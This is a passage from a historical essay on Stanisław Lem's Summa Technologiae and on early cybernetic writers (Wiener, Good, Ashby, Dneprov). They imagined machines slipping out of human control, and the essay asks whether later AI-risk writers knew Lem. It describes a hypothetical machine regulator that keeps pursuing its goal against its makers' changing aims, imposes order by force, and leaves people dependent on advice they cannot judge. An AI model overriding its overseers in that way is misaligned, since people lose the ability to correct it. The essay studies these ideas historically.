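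Few participants in these debates discussed whether machines that surpass people would remain under control. In 1961 Benedikt found it reassuring that a learning machine keeps the goal people have set. But Wiener's war-game machine is dangerous because it keeps the goal it was given. Benedikt first used Wiener's example of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally and with disastrous results, in 1978.

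Lem responded much sooner. Just before describing his machine regulator of society, he refers to the chapter on the unpredictable results of such machines' actions that Wiener added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). The regulator is Lem's own example of such results.

At about the same time, Americans were discussing whether anyone could stop the technology. In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether to halt the technology before it was too late. Fano compared this to trying to keep a river from the sea. People could build dams to control the flow, he said, but anyone who tried to stop it would be swamped. Lem also thought a ban was unrealistic, but he was less confident that people could control the technology.

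### Lem's reply to the official answer

Lem accepted part of the official answer. He imagined a machine that had to keep a capitalist economy stable despite its natural swings between boom and slump. The best solution it found might be to nationalise the factories or cut profits by half, but the owners would refuse. With private property untouchable, the machine would have fewer options and might be able to keep order only by force. Lem compared this to holding up a collapsing building with iron clamps.

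But Lem thought that even a newly designed society could come into conflict with its regulator once its goals had changed. Public ownership would not prevent this. He did not call this society socialist, but a Polish reader could easily have made the connection.

Wiener advised putting the right purpose into the machine, but Lem argued that the right purpose may not stay right. Konior uses Lem's point against the philosopher William MacAskill, who urges people in *What We Owe the Future* to act now for the benefit of very distant generations. She replies that morality changes over time and that nobody can know what those generations will value. Her objection is strongest for the very distant future and less persuasive for the next few decades, since it is a fairly safe guess that people will still want to be alive and free.

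Lem was more complacent about deliberate replacement. He wrote that defending human superiority against machines would make sense only if somebody wanted to replace people throughout civilisation, and that nobody intended to. This is not very reassuring, because the builders of the regulator he described lose control of it without intending to.

### Who had the ideas first

Later writers on the danger that advanced AI could pose to humanity usually trace their ideas to Wiener and to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and had already described it in a lecture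 at IBM in 1959. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The English translation of Lem's *Summa* includes later revisions and in one place cites a Soviet article from 1966, so not every passage dates from the first edition of 1964. The pages on the regulator very probably do, because they treat the thalidomide scandal and the defeat of President Kennedy's health-care plans as current affairs.

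| Idea | In the bloc | In the West |
|---|---|---|
| Machines far more intelligent than people | Lem, 1964 | Ashby, 1956; Good, 1959 and 1965 |
| Machines that nobody understands | Lem, 1964 | Ashby, 1956; Wiener, 1960 |
| Goals that diverge from what the makers wanted | Dneprov, 1958; Lem, 1964 | Wiener, 1950; Wiener, 1960 |
| Gradual loss of control | Lem, 1964 | Wiener, 1960 |
| Machines that improve machines | Dneprov, 1958; Lem, 1973 | von Neumann, 1948; Good, 1959 and 1965 |

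*Summa Technologiae* appeared a year before Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, but Lem credited Ashby with the idea of an intelligence amplifier. Lem's own contribution was to argue that a civilisation might need one when it ran out of scientists.

**Opaque machines.** Ashby had explained in 1956 how to study a black box, and Wiener warned in *Science* that learning machines might develop strategies that baffled their programmers. Lem observed that people once knew both how to use their tools and how they worked. In an industrial society, nobody understands every device, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole still has the knowledge. Lem thought cybernetics could produce a device that nobody understands, in which case society as a whole would lack that knowledge too.

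Dneprov's "Suema" came out two years before the *Science* paper but eight years after Wiener used the monkey's paw. Lem made the problem harder to solve by imagining a regulator that has a reasonable goal and reports its plans to a board, whereas Wiener's machines have a badly chosen goal. Lem also saw that several machines could do damage together. A machine that runs one steelworks might do its job so well that it bankrupts every competitor and brings down the national economy.

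Lem's best claim to originality is the idea that people could lose control gradually, by coming to depend on advice they cannot judge. In Wiener's account, people lose control because the machine is faster than they are, so slowing it down would solve the problem. That would not help in Lem's account, where people already have as much time as they like.

**Machines improving machines.** The bloc's claim to originality is weakest on this idea. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that an automaton above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than itself. The 1960 Moscow edition of Turing's paper included the lecture as an appendix, so Kolmogorov very probably knew it when he raised the question of machine reproduction in 1961. Dneprov's crabs improve only at getting metal. The self-improving machines of "Golem XIV" are much closer to Good's intelligence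 explosion, but Lem published that story eight years after Good's paper.

### How independent they were

Lem had access to Western work. The bibliography of *Summa* lists the second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, two books by Ashby and Turing's 1950 paper. Majewski notes that Lem and Wiener also both refer to von Neumann and to Kolmogorov, whose earlier work on probability had contributed to cybernetics. Kolmogorov had read Ashby and Turing. Influence therefore went in both directions, although on machine control most of it came from the West.

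Lem was independent only in a weaker sense. He started from books that Western readers also had, but drew conclusions from them that Wiener and Ashby had not. He also reached his account of dependence before Good published his paper.

Dneprov's independence is harder to judge. He was a physicist who wrote about computers, so he may well have known of Wiener's ideas, but he could have written "Suema" without them. Wiener had taken the monkey's paw from an English horror story and the apprentice from a poem by Goethe. The revolt of artificial workers was also familiar in the region long before cybernetics, from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot".

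### Whether writers on AI risk knew them

Later writers clearly knew the work of Wiener and Good. The American author Vernor Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which superhuman intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also quoted him in *Superintelligence* (2014). On LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how strongly the 1960 paper overlaps with the forum's themes. The writer's evident surprise suggests that even Wiener's warning had not been common knowledge there.

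*The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), by the science writer Lee Billings, describes the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where entrepreneurs and researchers discussed machines that might make people obsolete. Billings talked there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that artificial minds might rapidly destroy the planet. In the evenings, Billings read fragments of Lem's *Summa* in a motel. When he asked around, very few people had heard of the book, or even of Lem.

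These were one journalist's conversations, but the publishing history supports him. Only fragments of *Summa* were available in English until 2013, while Lem's fiction was easier to find. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted three of his stories in *The Mind's I* (1981), a popular anthology on minds and machines, so some writers on AI risk may have known his stories but not his forecast.

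After the whole of *Summa* appeared in English, some readers noticed its resemblance to the later debate. *Strange consciousness* reprints a 2014 essay that finds a "grim and sober singularity" in the book. *The future of AI*, the study of *The Cyberiad*, lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among its references. These authors already knew the later debate when they came to Lem, so their work is evidence that he anticipated parts of it, but not that he influenced it.
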